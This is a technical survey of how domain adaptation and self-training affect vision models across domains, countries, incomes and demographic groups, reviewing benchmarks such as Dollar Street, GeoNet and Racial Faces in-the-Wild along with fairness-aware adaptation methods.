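### When self-training removes a shortcut

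Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) prove in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* that self-training can eliminate a model's reliance on a shortcut, even though the training objective doesn't specify which feature is the shortcut.

They analyse a linear classifier with score w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂, where x₁ is the true cue and x₂ is a spurious feature. In the source domain, x₂ is correlated with the label, but in the target domain it is unrelated to both the label and x₁. Training minimises the average of exp(−|score|), a stand-in for entropy, and rescales the weights to length 1 after each step. A version of pseudo-labelling that relabels the images after every step gives exactly the same result.

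In the target domain, the spurious feature only adds noise to the score. Suppose it adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability.

| Score from the true cue | Average loss with the shortcut | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.077 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.209 | 0.135 |
| 0.5 | 0.415 | 0.607 |

Training on images where the true cue is clear leads the model to drop the shortcut, because doing so lowers the loss. Training on images where the true cue is weak leads it to keep the shortcut, which lowers the loss by moving scores away from zero.

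Now suppose that 80 percent of the images belong to group A, with a score of 3, and 20 percent to group B, with a score of 0.5. The average loss is 0.144 with the shortcut and 0.161 without it, so the model keeps it. If group A's score were only 2, the losses would be 0.250 and 0.230, and the model would drop it. A majority that the model already classifies very confidently gives it little reason to change. (This calculation holds the weight on the true cue fixed. Rescaling the weights would strengthen that cue as the shortcut shrinks, which makes dropping the shortcut more attractive.)

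Chen and colleagues describe the same kind of failure, in which the model is confident about the majority and uncertain about the minority, but the conditions of their theorem exclude it. The target images must form well-separated clusters along the true cue, without sharp isolated peaks. The source model must be fairly accurate on the target domain and must not rely too heavily on the spurious feature. In the target domain, that feature must be normally distributed and independent of the label, so the theorem doesn't apply if women are still more likely than men to be nurses in the target hospital.

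Their experiments with small nonlinear networks agree with the theory. On CelebA, they trained a network to recognise gender from source images in which hair colour matched gender perfectly. Self-training on faces without that match raised accuracy from 81 to 88 percent. On coloured digits, self-training raised accuracy from 82 to 91 percent when colour predicted the digit 95 percent of the time in the source domain, but lowered it from 72 to 67 percent when that figure was 97 percent.

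These are overall accuracies, so they do not show whether accuracy rose for every group. In a two-class version of the digits, self-training corrected the model's predictions on 349 of 10,000 test images and introduced errors on 86 that it had previously classified correctly.

The condition on starting accuracy matters for bias transfer. If a pretrained backbone makes gender easy to use, the source model may rely on gender slightly more than a model built on a control backbone would. If that extra reliance moves the model past the point where self-training starts to fail, a small difference between the backbones could become a large one after adaptation. Testing on the source images would not reveal this, because both models might do equally well on them.

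Chen and colleagues recommend collecting large, diverse unlabelled datasets when labelling is impractical. This is sensible if the source model is accurate enough for each group. If the model systematically misclassifies photographs from group B, adding more of them won't correct their pseudo-labels.

### Bringing a second pretrained network back in

Errors in pseudo-labels are easier to catch if a second network also classifies the same images. Training on the source domain can damage useful pretrained features. Zhang and colleagues tested features on the real photographs in Office-Home by fitting a classifier with the true target labels. Accuracy was 86.0 percent with an ImageNet backbone, but fell to 83.3 percent after the backbone was trained on clip art. For adaptation from art to clip art, source training instead raised accuracy from 65.5 to 69.5 percent. Maracani and colleagues also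 found that fine-tuning on the source domain sometimes severely lowers the adapted model's accuracy.

Co-learn (Zhang et al., 2022) uses a frozen pretrained network alongside the model being adapted. It builds a classifier from class averages of the frozen features, much as SHOT does. If the two networks agree on an image, their shared prediction becomes the pseudo-label. If they disagree and only one is confident, Co-learn uses the confident network's prediction. Otherwise it leaves the image out. The developer discards the frozen network after adaptation.

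In a test on three pairs of Office-Home domains, this rule averaged 77.7 percent accuracy, compared with 67.0 percent when using only the adapting model's own confident predictions. This is further evidence that confidence alone is a poor filter.

*Source-Free Domain Adaptation Guided by Vision and Vision-Language Pre-Training* (Zhang, Shen and Foo, 2024) extends the method. Its version, Co-learn++, uses CLIP as the second network and also uses CLIP's text-based classifier.

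| Method | Office-Home | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|
| SHOT | 71.9% | 82.4% |
| SHOT with Co-learn, using the original ImageNet backbone | 72.4% | 84.1% |
| SHOT with Co-learn, using a stronger ImageNet backbone | 75.7% | 85.2% |
| SHOT with Co-learn++, using CLIP | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Co-learn++ without SHOT | 87.1% | 91.1% |
| CLIP alone, with no adaptation | 81.5% | 90.2% |

Bringing back the original backbone helped only slightly, so most of the improvement came from a better second network. On VisDA-C, the model adapted with Co-learn++ was less than one point more accurate than CLIP itself.

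Per-class results show what the adapted model learned from CLIP. The table compares Co-learn using only CLIP's image features with Co-learn++, which adds the text classifier.

| Class in VisDA-C | Image features only | With the text classifier | CLIP alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 41.6% | 70.1% | 70.2% |
| Bus | 81.0% | 90.9% | 93.3% |
| Car | 83.0% | 77.8% | 73.5% |
| Person | 84.8% | 80.1% | 73.0% |

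Adding the text classifier moved the model's accuracy toward CLIP's in 11 of the 12 classes. It fixed the model's poor recognition of trucks but made the model worse at the classes where CLIP was weaker.

Pseudo-labels could pass on social biases in the same way. Yasser and colleagues tested a CLIP model that mistook most female doctors for nurses. If a developer used that model to guide the adaptation of an occupation recogniser, the model's confident mistakes would become training labels. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy by class and by dataset but not by social group, so how often this happens is unknown. "Person" is one of their classes, but they do not say which people the model missed.

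The second network also makes the cause of a group gap harder to find. An auditor who replaces only the source model's initial backbone could see no change in the gap and conclude that pretraining played no part, even if the bias came from CLIP's pretraining. A proper control has to replace each pretrained network separately.

### Recent evidence on social groups

There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how self-training affects social groups in vision, and the closest work addresses related problems. Asiaee and Aryan study fairness with labelled source data and unlabelled target data, but they adjust decision thresholds instead of retraining on pseudo-labels, and they assume the developer knows each target example's group. Gupta and colleagues describe the effect of different adaptation strategies on subgroups as not well understood, even for methods that train on labelled X-rays.

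The most direct recent result comes from speech recognition. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment that applied existing test-time adaptation methods to children's speech. The methods slightly reduced errors overall, but the gains varied from child to child, and the error rate rose for some.

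## Adapting object recognition to other countries and incomes

Most tests of adaptation involve a change of style, such as from photographs to clip art. A few researchers have instead adapted object recognisers to photographs from other parts of the world. Adaptation usually recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost on these photographs, and on the largest dataset it often lowered accuracy further.

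### Photographs of ordinary homes

The Dollar Street household photographs come from the Gapminder project, which set out to show how people live at different income levels. Each photograph is labeled with the country and the household's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. Incomes range from $26.90 to $19,671, according to *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025).

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra et al., 2019) used these pictures to test five commercial recognition services, including Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's, and one network trained on public data. The version tested covered 264 homes in 54 countries and 117 kinds of object, excluding abstract categories such as "most loved item". Human judges counted a system's answer as correct if any of its top five labels matched the object.

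All six object recognition systems were less accurate on pictures from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10 percent lower for homes with incomes under $50 a month than for homes with incomes over $3,500 a month. It was about 15 points higher for pictures from the United States than for pictures from Somalia or Burkina Faso. All six systems labelled soap in a Nepalese home as food. When the soap was in a British home, three systems labelled the picture as a sink or tap, and another labelled it as a soap dispenser.

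DeVries and colleagues suggest two causes. Image collections contain few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, and their builders usually use English words to search for pictures. Searching Flickr for "wedding" or "spices" in Hindi brings up visibly different images from searching in English. Both causes could affect a pretraining corpus as well as a set of labelled source images, so we can't tell from them whether the corpus or the labelled images are responsible for the errors.

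Some of the gap may also come from the labels. Dollar Street sometimes labels objects by their use, so "refrigerator" can mean pots that keep food cool. *Culture Affordance Atlas* gives the example of a straw mat labelled "bed", and adds to each picture the name of the object it shows. A prediction of "straw mat" would be correct, but would count as an error under the original label.

### Four kinds of shift

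Context shift, subpopulation shift and changes in label frequencies often occur together in geographic moves, along with a fourth kind, design shift.

| Shift | What changes between source and target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context shift | The surroundings of an object within a category | Basketball courts indoors or outdoors |
| Design shift | The look of the object itself | Candles and castles in the United States and Asia |
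| Subpopulation shift | The mix of varieties within a category | Electric and manual toothbrushes |
| Label shift, or prior shift | How common each category is | Baseball stadiums in the United States, monasteries in Asia |

Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023), in *GeoNet*, express three of these in one formula. If b is the background of an image, f the object in the foreground and y the label, then

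P(x, y) = P(b | y) × P(f | y) × P(y).

Context shift changes the first factor, design shift changes the second, and label shift changes the third. The formula assumes that, within a category, the background is independent of the object's appearance. This assumption may well fail when incomes differ, since a home with bar soap may also be less likely to have a tiled bathroom.

Subpopulation shift can lower accuracy even if the model recognises each variety as well as before. Suppose a recogniser finds 90 percent of pump bottles and 40 percent of soap bars. If bars make up 10 percent of the soap in the source domain, it finds 85 percent of all soap there. If they make up 60 percent in the target domain, it finds only 60 percent, and training on more pictures of pump bottles would do little to help.

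The terms overlap. Prabhu and colleagues formally define subpopulation shift as any change in P(x | y), the distribution of whole images within a category, so a change of background also counts.

### From North America and Europe to other continents

Prabhu and colleagues built two tests, the household test and GeoYFCC. GeoYFCC has 68 categories of Flickr pictures, with 24,100 source images from North America and 59,400 target images from Asia, South America and Australia. A program had labeled the pictures by matching their tags to category names. To limit labeling errors, the team dropped categories in which a model trained on source images got no more than 25 percent right, then checked samples from the rest by eye.

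The study compared four domain adaptation methods. MMD and DANN align the features of the two domains. SENTRY checks whether the model's prediction for an image stays the same across randomly altered versions, then raises the model's confidence if it does and lowers it if it doesn't. Selective self-training (SST) uses the model's predictions as pseudo-labels when its confidence is at least 90 percent, and balances the predicted classes. The scores are accuracies on the target domain, averaged over categories.

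| Model | Dollar Street | GeoYFCC |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 54.7% | 42.9% |
| DANN | 54.8% | 42.6% |
| SENTRY | 55.7% | 42.6% |
| MMD | 55.8% | 43.5% |
| SST | 58.7% | 45.2% |
| Target-supervised | 67.7% | 56.8% |

The simplest method did best, but SENTRY and SST used a modified network that rescales the features before the last layer, which may explain some of SST's lead over the source-only model.

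The target-supervised model also had more labelled training data than the source-only model, so geography may not explain the whole gap between them. On Dollar Street, the target-supervised model was trained on about 7,050 labelled images (80 percent of the target domain), and the source-only model on about 2,640. Training on 7,050 labelled images from North America and Europe might have closed some of the gap without any images of Asian homes.

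### Where the adapted model fails

The SST model did worse than the target-supervised model in most categories. Prabhu and colleagues used heat maps to see which parts of an image most influenced wrong answers. The model often responded to the background, especially in surroundings that were rare in the source images. These are selected examples, so they show that context causes errors but not how many.

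Nobody had labelled the varieties within each category, so to study subpopulation shift, the team grouped each category's images into clusters using features from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They then measured how much the mix of clusters changed between domains. In the 40 Dollar Street categories with the largest change, the correlation between that change and the adapted model's shortfall was 0.44. On GeoYFCC it was 0.39.

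With 40 categories, a correlation of 0.44 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.66, so the link is probably real but could be weak. The clusters also depend on a pretrained backbone. If its features cannot distinguish two kinds of stove, the measure will miss a change in the proportion of each, which is a case where a pretrained weakness might matter. Some clusters may also reflect backgrounds, because the features describe whole images.

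For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared about 14,000 Dollar Street pictures with three typical pictures of the same category and recorded differences in pose, size, style and other factors. Comparing an adapted model's errors with these human descriptions could show which kinds of picture it still gets wrong, without relying on another network's features.

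### From the United States to Asia

GeoNet is much larger than either of these benchmarks, with more than 750,000 images. One part covers 205 kinds of scene and another covers 600 kinds of object. Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker used eight methods to adapt a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Model, United States to Asia | Scenes | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| DANN | 29.6% | 32.9% |
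| Best of the eight methods (MemSAC) | 34.7% | 36.7% |
| Target-supervised | 49.6% | 60.4% |

The team also adapted models in the opposite direction, from Asia to the United States. All eight methods scored below the source-only model in both directions on both tasks. The team used the settings recommended in each method's original paper. Tuning them might have improved some results, but the lack of tuning is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

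Adaptation also did not change which categories were most affected. Before adaptation, the scenes with the largest drops included kitchens, mausoleums and assembly lines, and the ranking looked much the same after adaptation with two of the methods.

Label shift is a plausible cause, since strict alignment does badly when some categories are more common in one domain than in the other. To measure how much it contributes, GeoNet used a balanced version of its data with roughly 200 to 300 images per category, which meant dropping about a quarter of the categories. The source-trained model's drop in accuracy between American and Asian test images shrank from 20.1 to 12.9 points for scenes and from 19.4 to 15.4 for objects. Most of the drop remained, probably because of differences in context and design. The eight adaptation methods were not rerun on the balanced data, so we don't know whether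 they would have worked better there.

The kinds of error fit this explanation. Accuracy dropped least for food, which looks much the same in both places. It fell considerably for animals, which also look similar in both places but have different habitats. In one picture, the model responded to the right object, an oil lamp, but classified it as a bouquet.

The target-supervised score for scenes may be too low because the Asian training labels came from Flickr tags. The team searched Flickr for category names in English and six other languages and used the matching tag as the label, whereas people labelled the Asian test images and the American training images. Cleaner Asian training labels would probably raise the target-supervised score and make adaptation look even less effective.

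Images from different regions outside the West are not interchangeable either. On a test set of 8,358 African scenes, the model trained on American images got 32.2 percent right and the one trained on Asian images got 26.8 percent. The noisier labels may explain part of this gap, but a developer cannot assume that training on images from Asia will prepare a model for Africa.

### How much of the gap adaptation closes

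The GeoNet paper defines relative accuracy gain as

100 × (adapted accuracy − source-only accuracy) / (target-supervised accuracy − source-only accuracy).

It is 0 if adaptation brings no improvement, 100 if adaptation works as well as training on labels from the target domain, and negative if adaptation makes results worse. For the best method on Dollar Street, it is 100 × (58.71 − 54.66) / (67.73 − 54.66), or 31 percent.

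| Test | Relative accuracy gain of the best method |
|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 31% |
| GeoYFCC | 17% |
| GeoNet objects, United States to Asia | −1% |
| GeoNet scenes, United States to Asia | −12% |

These figures overstate the benefit of adaptation because they use whichever method turned out best. A developer without target labels would not know which one to pick. With DANN, the gain would have been 1 percent on Dollar Street and −50 percent on GeoNet scenes.

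The formula has the same form as the benefit ratio that Zhu and colleagues proposed for comparing groups, but these papers apply it only to the whole target domain, which can hide a growing gap between groups. Suppose half the target images come from poorer homes and half from richer ones. If adaptation leaves accuracy at 40 percent for poorer homes and raises it from 69.4 to 77.4 percent for richer homes, the average rises from 54.7 to 58.7 percent, as on Dollar Street. The relative gain is again 31 percent, but the income gap has grown by eight points.

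### Adapting to poorer homes

Prabhu and colleagues did not study income, although they acknowledge that homes can differ more within a region than between regions. *Classification for everyone* (Jindal, Singh and Gadgil, 2023), a small study, examined income by using Dollar Street homes with more than $600 a month as the source domain and the others as the target domain. It counted a prediction as correct if the right label was among the model's top five.

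A ResNet-18 trained on pictures from the richer homes scored 86.4 percent on other pictures from richer homes and 63.4 percent on pictures from poorer ones. Training on pictures from the poorer homes raised the score for poorer homes to 74.4 percent. Labels from the target domain therefore closed 11 points of the 23-point gap. The remaining 12 points could be due to harder pictures, fewer training images or weaker pretrained features for objects in poorer homes, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

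They then tried an adversarial method that trains a second network to give pictures of poorer homes features similar to those of richer homes. The paper gives no score for the adapted model and reports only that the results were worse than expected and that the shift may have been too large. This is weak evidence against the method, but it gives no reason to expect alignment to work better across incomes than across continents.

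Jindal and colleagues had more success with labelled pictures from all income levels. In one version, they changed the loss to give less weight to images the model already classified confidently. Accuracy across income levels had ranged from about 82.5 to 90 percent, and now ranged from 82.5 to 87.5. The range narrowed only because the highest accuracy fell.

### Help from captions

Text classifiers may transfer across countries better than image classifiers. Kalluri, Majumder and Chandraker (2024), in *Tell, Don't Show!*, compared a classifier trained on GeoNet images with one trained on the accompanying text. Moving from the United States to Asia reduced the image classifier's performance by 17.1 percent and the text classifier's by 9.5 percent.

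The LaGTran method trains a text classifier on the captions and labels of the source images, then uses it to predict pseudo-labels for the target images from their captions. It then trains an image classifier on the labelled source images and the pseudo-labelled target images, and this classifier needs no text once trained.

| Model, United States to Asia | Scenes | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, source-only | 44.9% | 52.5% |
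| The same, best adaptation from images alone | 46.2% | 56.8% |
| CLIP, without further training | 43.4% | 49.8% |
| Vision transformer with LaGTran | 56.1% | 63.7% |

This updates the 2023 result in two ways. With a vision transformer, a newer image-only method did improve on the source-only model, by 1.3 points for scenes and 4.3 for objects. LaGTran improved on it by about 11 points on both tasks. The paper has no target-supervised score for this backbone on GeoNet, so its relative accuracy gain is unknown. (LaGTran scores above the target-supervised ResNet-50, but the backbones differ.)

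For scenes, however, much of LaGTran's benefit seems to come from text that nearly states the category. The GeoNet team found the Asian scene images by searching for category names in their tags, and LaGTran's text includes the tags. The text for a picture of a monastery may therefore contain the word "monastery", sometimes in another language. Kalluri, Majumder and Chandraker considered this problem and tested a baseline that matches the text to the category names without any source labels. It scored 53.1 percent for scenes, only three points below LaGTran, and 49.7 percent for objects, 14 points below.

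A family's photograph of its kitchen usually has no tags. A captioning model could supply the text, as one did for LaGTran on DomainNet, a set of photographs, drawings and paintings. LaGTran averaged 72.4 percent on that set against 69.6 for the best image-only method, a much smaller lead. The captioning model would also be another pretrained network, and if it mislabels a bar of soap as cheese, the target pseudo-label will probably be wrong too.

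In *Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition*, Buettner, Malakouti and colleagues (2024) adapted CLIP with text rather than target images. Plain CLIP recognised 64.3 percent of Dollar Street objects in Europe and 46.9 percent in Africa. The team added the country's name to the prompt, along with descriptions from the language model GPT-3 of how the object might look there. Accuracy rose to 65.5 percent in Europe and 50.8 percent in Africa, which narrowed the gap from 17.4 to 14.7 percentage points.

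Buettner and colleagues also trained CLIP's prompts on 16 European pictures per category, while keeping each category's vector close to GPT-3's descriptions of that object in 49 countries outside Europe. Accuracy was higher than with the strongest existing way of training prompts, by 3.4 points in low-income homes, 1.5 in middle-income homes and 0.7 in high-income homes. The new prompts also beat prompts trained on 12 labelled pictures per category from the target regions, 1,140 in all. A developer with no pictures from a region can therefore still get some of the benefit, provided the language model's descriptions are right, though Buettner and colleagues warn that they may be wrong or exaggerated.

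### Where current models stand

Progress in general accuracy has not closed the regional gap. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) tested 98 models on Dollar Street without adapting them. ResNets were on average 14.5 points less accurate on images from Africa than on images from Europe, and the best CLIP model was 17.0 points less accurate. As models improved on ImageNet, their accuracy rose almost twice as fast on the European images as on the African ones. Neither more training data nor larger networks narrowed the difference.

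DINOv3, from 2025, still has a 14-point gap between the two regions, though its developers tested it differently. The 2026 results in *STAMP*, where better models gained more in richer homes, come from households with incomes of $210 to $1,841 a month. They leave out both ends of the income range, so they provide little evidence about the poorest homes.

The choice of pretraining data does make a difference. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compares image-text models trained on ordinary English web data with models trained on data that a CLIP model had filtered for quality. The scores appear to be error rates, since they fall as training is scaled up. In all five settings, filtering lowered the error on Western benchmarks by 0.9 to 3.4 points and raised it on Dollar Street by 1.5 to 6.2 points. A developer who chose between these models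 by their scores on Western benchmarks would pick the one that does worse in the rest of the world.

This is close to a control-backbone test for geography, but it has no adaptation step. It is still unknown whether the filtered model would catch up after being adapted to unlabelled household pictures.

### How much of the gap comes from the backbone

The adaptation experiments can't answer this, because neither Prabhu and colleagues nor the GeoNet team included a control backbone. The GeoNet team separately compared backbones of different sizes, including CLIP and a network pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, by fine-tuning them on American images and testing them on Asian ones. The largest pretraining sets helped, but every backbone did better when trained on labelled Asian images instead. This test involved no adaptation, and the backbones differed in much more than their geographic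 bias.

Newer architectures alone don't seem to reduce the accuracy lost between American and Asian images. In UDA-Bench, Kalluri and colleagues took five kinds of network pretrained on ImageNet and trained them on American scenes. The networks' accuracy on Asian scenes ranged from 36.1 to 42.5 percent, but all five scored 20.1 to 21.3 points lower on Asian scenes than on American ones.

The same study did test adaptation with different pretraining data. Label-trained backbones did better when pretrained on places, and they kept a lead after adaptation to Asian scenes. Self-supervised backbones showed the same pattern. With SwAV, a method based on clustering, the lead was 6.5 points before adaptation and 4.8 after. With MAE, it was 2.3 before and 2.9 after. But the pretraining datasets differed in subject matter, and neither was built to be more balanced between countries or incomes, so we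 cannot infer from this result how much of a regional gap comes from regional bias in pretraining.

An experiment by Richards and colleagues suggests that the features may contribute less to the gap than its size implies. They took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer on labelled Dollar Street pictures. The difference between the best and worst regions fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points on Dollar Street, and from 4.9 to 1.6 points on the GeoDE object set, which was not used in the retraining.

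Since the backbone did not change, its features must already have contained much of the information needed to recognise these objects in Africa. Wang and Russakovsky's experiment also suggests this, because adding a few more household pictures helped more than changing the backbone. However, the original last layer classified images into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, while the new one was trained on Dollar Street's own categories. Average accuracy rose from 23.5 to 76.8 percent, so the two models were doing rather different tasks, and the gap may have narrowed partly because the labels matched better.

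The remaining 5.5 points could come from the frozen features, harder pictures, or labels that fit some homes badly. Finding out would require repeating the retraining with a backbone pretrained on a more geographically balanced corpus.

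## Adapting across groups of people in face and medical images

The geographic tests average over everyone in a region, so they don't show which people gain from adaptation. Many face and medical datasets record the race, sex or age of the person in each image, so researchers can compare a model's accuracy for each group before and after adaptation.

### Treating a group as the target domain

A developer whose model works best for one group can treat the other groups as target domains. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2018) did this in *Racial Faces in-the-Wild* for face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Their source domain was 468,000 labelled photographs of 10,000 Caucasian people. Their three target domains were Indian, Asian and African faces, with about 50,000 unlabelled photographs each.

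They also built a test with 6,000 difficult pairs of photographs per group. Four commercial services averaged 90.3 percent accuracy on the Caucasian pairs and 81.9 percent on the African pairs, so their error rate was almost twice as high for African faces.

Self-training usually takes its pseudo-labels from the source classifier. That doesn't work here because the classifier can only identify people from the source domain, none of whom appear in the target domain. The method therefore has three stages.

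The method first trains the network on the labelled Caucasian faces, with an MMD penalty that pulls the source and target features together. It then calculates the cosine similarity between every two target faces and links those above a threshold. It treats each large enough linked set as one person and trains the network on these assigned identities. This stage leaves out faces that don't belong to such a set.

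The last stage uses all the target faces. It adds a mutual information loss, L_M, built from the same two entropy terms that SHOT later used, to reward confident predictions spread over many identities. The whole objective is

L = L_C + α × (sum of MMD² over the aligned layers) + β × L_M,

where L_C is the classification loss on the source faces.

The table gives accuracy on the difficult pairs. Without adaptation, the network scored 94.78 percent on Caucasian faces.

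| Model | Indian | Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 90.48% | 86.27% | 85.13% |
| MMD alignment alone | 91.78% | 87.78% | 86.30% |
| Full method | 93.55% | 89.87% | 88.88% |
| Full method, with a stricter loss on the invented identities | 94.15% | 91.15% | 91.42% |

Plain alignment closed 30 percent of the accuracy gap between Indian and Caucasian faces, 18 percent of the gap for Asian faces and 12 percent for African faces. The best version closed 85, 57 and 65 percent, respectively. Most of the improvement for African faces came from the clustering. Accuracy on those faces was 85.52 percent without clustering and 88.12 percent without the mutual information loss.

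These are unusually good results for adaptation without target labels. Wang and colleagues also trained networks on labelled faces of 7,000 people from a single group. These networks scored 90.37 percent for Indian, 91.27 for Asian and 90.88 for African faces. The best adapted models did about as well or better, though they used far more images in total.

For this to work, someone has to sort the unlabelled faces by race to create the target domains. The clustering also needs several photographs of each person, which a celebrity collection has but many others don't. And if the network places different African people too close together, which is the problem adaptation is supposed to fix, the clustering may merge them into one identity.

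The comparison between groups is also incomplete, because Wang and colleagues adapted a separate model for each target group and did not report how well these models recognise Caucasian faces. The percentages above therefore compare adapted models with an unadapted one. A real system would need to choose a model by each person's apparent race, or use one model for everyone, which they did not test.

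To find out where the gap came from, they trained the same network on two labelled collections of similar size, one about 85 percent Caucasian and one with equal numbers of people from the four groups. The gap between Caucasian and African faces was 7.2 points after training on the mostly Caucasian collection and 2.9 after training on the balanced one, so the mix of training faces seems to explain more than half of the gap. This is close to a control-backbone test, but the bias came from the task's own labelled faces, so the result does not show that bias transfers from a general-purpose backbone.

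Wang and colleagues suggest that the rest arises because features are harder to extract from darker faces, especially in dim light. The test may also contribute, because they chose the difficult pairs by cosine similarity, and those pairs may not be equally hard in every group.

### Adding fairness to the objective

The training objective in plain domain adaptation has no term for the gap between groups. In *Racial Faces in-the-Wild*, each group was its own domain, so aligning the domains also aligned the groups. Usually, though, both domains contain people from every group, so aligning the domains may not align the groups.

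Several methods address this. *Fair Classification via Domain Adaptation* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) transfers knowledge of who belongs to which group. *Preserving Fairness in AI under Domain Shift* (Stan and Rostami, 2023) and *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2022) try to keep a fair classifier fair in a new domain. *Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness. And they get along* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2022) requires a model to treat similar individuals alike.

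| Method | Needed in the source domain | Needed in the target domain | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Groups | Task labels | Tables, text and faces |
| Stan and Rostami | Task labels and groups | Groups | Tables |
| An and colleagues | Task labels and groups | Groups | Tables and images |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Task labels and a measure of similarity | The same measure of similarity | Text |

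**Guessing the groups.** Liang and colleagues consider a company that knows the right answers in a new market but not the sex or race of the people there. Their method, FairDA, learns to predict the group from source data, adapts that predictor to the target domain, and uses its guesses to train a fair classifier. The objective is

L_A − α × L_d + L_Y − β × L_a.

L_A is the error in predicting groups in the source domain, and L_Y is the error in predicting task labels in the target domain. L_d is the loss of a classifier that predicts which domain the features come from, and L_a is the loss of a classifier that predicts the guessed group from the target features. As in DANN, the minus signs mean that the features are trained to make these two classifiers fail.

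The image test of FairDA used CelebA, divided into two domains by its "young" label, and the task was to predict which faces annotators had called attractive. The gap in true positive rates between women and men fell from 23.7 points with ordinary training to 18.9 with FairDA. Overall accuracy barely changed (86.4 against 86.3 percent), but F1, which combines the share of actual positives the model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell from 44.3 to 39.0 percent.

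Liang and colleagues did not compare their method with plain adaptation of the task classifier, but they did test what adapting the group predictor adds on COMPAS, a table of criminal records. The gap was 13.7 points with ordinary training, 7.7 with guesses from an unadapted predictor, and 4.2 with guesses from the adapted one.

They also prove that making the guessed groups look alike can make the true groups look alike. Let r₁ be the share of women among the people the predictor calls women, and r₀ their share among those it calls men. Then

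(difference in features between guessed groups) = (r₁ − r₀) × (difference in features between true groups).

If the left side is zero and the guesses are better than random, the true groups must have the same features too. The proof assumes that, within each true group, the predictor's mistakes are unrelated to the features. This assumption could easily fail in face images. For example, if a predictor mistakes women with short hair for men, its mistakes depend on hair length, which the features probably also record.

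**Keeping a fair classifier fair.** Stan and Rostami combine alignment with a penalty on features that reveal the group. They minimise

L_task + α × L_fair(source) + β × L_fair(target) + γ × L_SWD.

In the two L_fair terms, a classifier learns to predict sex from the features, and the feature extractor then changes to make the classifier fail. L_SWD, the sliced Wasserstein distance, measures how far apart the domains are. It projects both sets of features onto random lines and averages the distances between the two distributions on those lines.

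One test used census data to predict whether people had a high income. The source domain was White people with more than 12 years of education, and the target domain was non-White people with less. The method reduced the gap in true positive rates between women and men from 53 points without adaptation to 5, while balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positives and negatives) fell from 63 to 62 percent.

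Across nine such tests, the gap shrank in seven and stayed the same in two. In one of those two, the model failed completely on the criminal records, with 50 percent balanced accuracy and a gap of 100 points. The demographic parity gap was also 100 points, so the model's predictions in effect depended on sex alone. The comparison includes an unadapted model and four fairness methods for a single domain, but not alignment without the fairness terms, so it can't show how much those terms contribute.

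**Protecting the worst-off group in self-training.** An and colleagues explain why a model that looks fair in one domain can be unfair in another. Suppose it is equally accurate for women and men in indoor light but 20 points less accurate for women outdoors. If 90 percent of the source pictures are indoors, the gap there is 2 points. If only 10 percent of the target pictures are, it becomes 18 points, although the model is the same. (This assumes that each kind of light is equally common for women and men.)

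Their method builds on self-training that rewards a model for giving the same answer on altered versions of a picture. A small group contributes little to the average of this reward, so they calculate it by group and give more weight to groups where the model does badly. Under their assumptions,

gap ≤ 2 / (c − 1) × (γ + μ + c × R).

Here γ is the largest difference between groups in the error rate of the teacher, the model that supplies the pseudo-labels. μ is how often the new model may disagree with the teacher, and R is the share of the worst group's pictures for which an alteration changes the answer. c must be above 3, and is larger when the alterations better connect the pictures within each group.

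With c = 5, γ = 10 percent, μ = 5 percent and R = 1 percent, the gap can be at most 10 points. If R rises to 5 percent, the limit is 20 points. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the teacher is already reasonably fair in both domains, and checking this requires target labels.

An and colleagues report that the method preserved accuracy and fairness on image and tabular data. For faces, they used two datasets, UTKFace and FairFace, as the two domains. Lin and colleagues object that the datasets differ mainly in where their images came from, so the test may be easier than moving to a new setting.

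**Treating similar people alike.** Individual fairness compares people rather than groups. It requires the difference between two people's predictions to be no larger than a fixed multiple of the difference between the people themselves. Mukherjee and colleagues turn this into a penalty for adaptation:

(mean loss on the source examples) + λ × (1/n²) × Σ K(x_i, x_j) × (f(x_i) − f(x_j))².

The sum covers all pairs of source and target examples. K is large for pairs that should get the same prediction, such as two biographies that differ only in names and pronouns, so different predictions for them add a large penalty.

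They tested this on biographies, with occupation as the label. For each occupation they took the lower of the accuracies for women and men, then averaged these across occupations. Ordinary training scored 77.9 percent. The method that used unlabelled target examples in this way scored 77.6, while another individual fairness method that used only source examples scored 80.2. So the unlabelled data did not help here. The comparison did not include plain adaptation.

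They also tried the reverse, using adaptation methods such as DANN to make a model fairer. As in the face experiment, the groups became the domains, with men's biographies in one and women's in the other. Suppose the features are

x = A × u + b × z + noise,

where u describes the person's work and z is 1 for men and 0 for women. If a linear map Φ gives both groups the same distribution, their averages must match, so Φb must be zero and gender no longer affects the mapped features.

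The argument assumes that u is independent of z. In these biographies, most nurses are women and most attorneys are men, so perfect alignment would also remove some information about occupation. Aligning the groups made predictions somewhat more stable when names and pronouns changed, but it helped less than a method designed for individual fairness, which kept 97.7 percent of predictions unchanged. This test would be hard to repeat on images because there is no equally simple way to change only a person's gender in a photograph.

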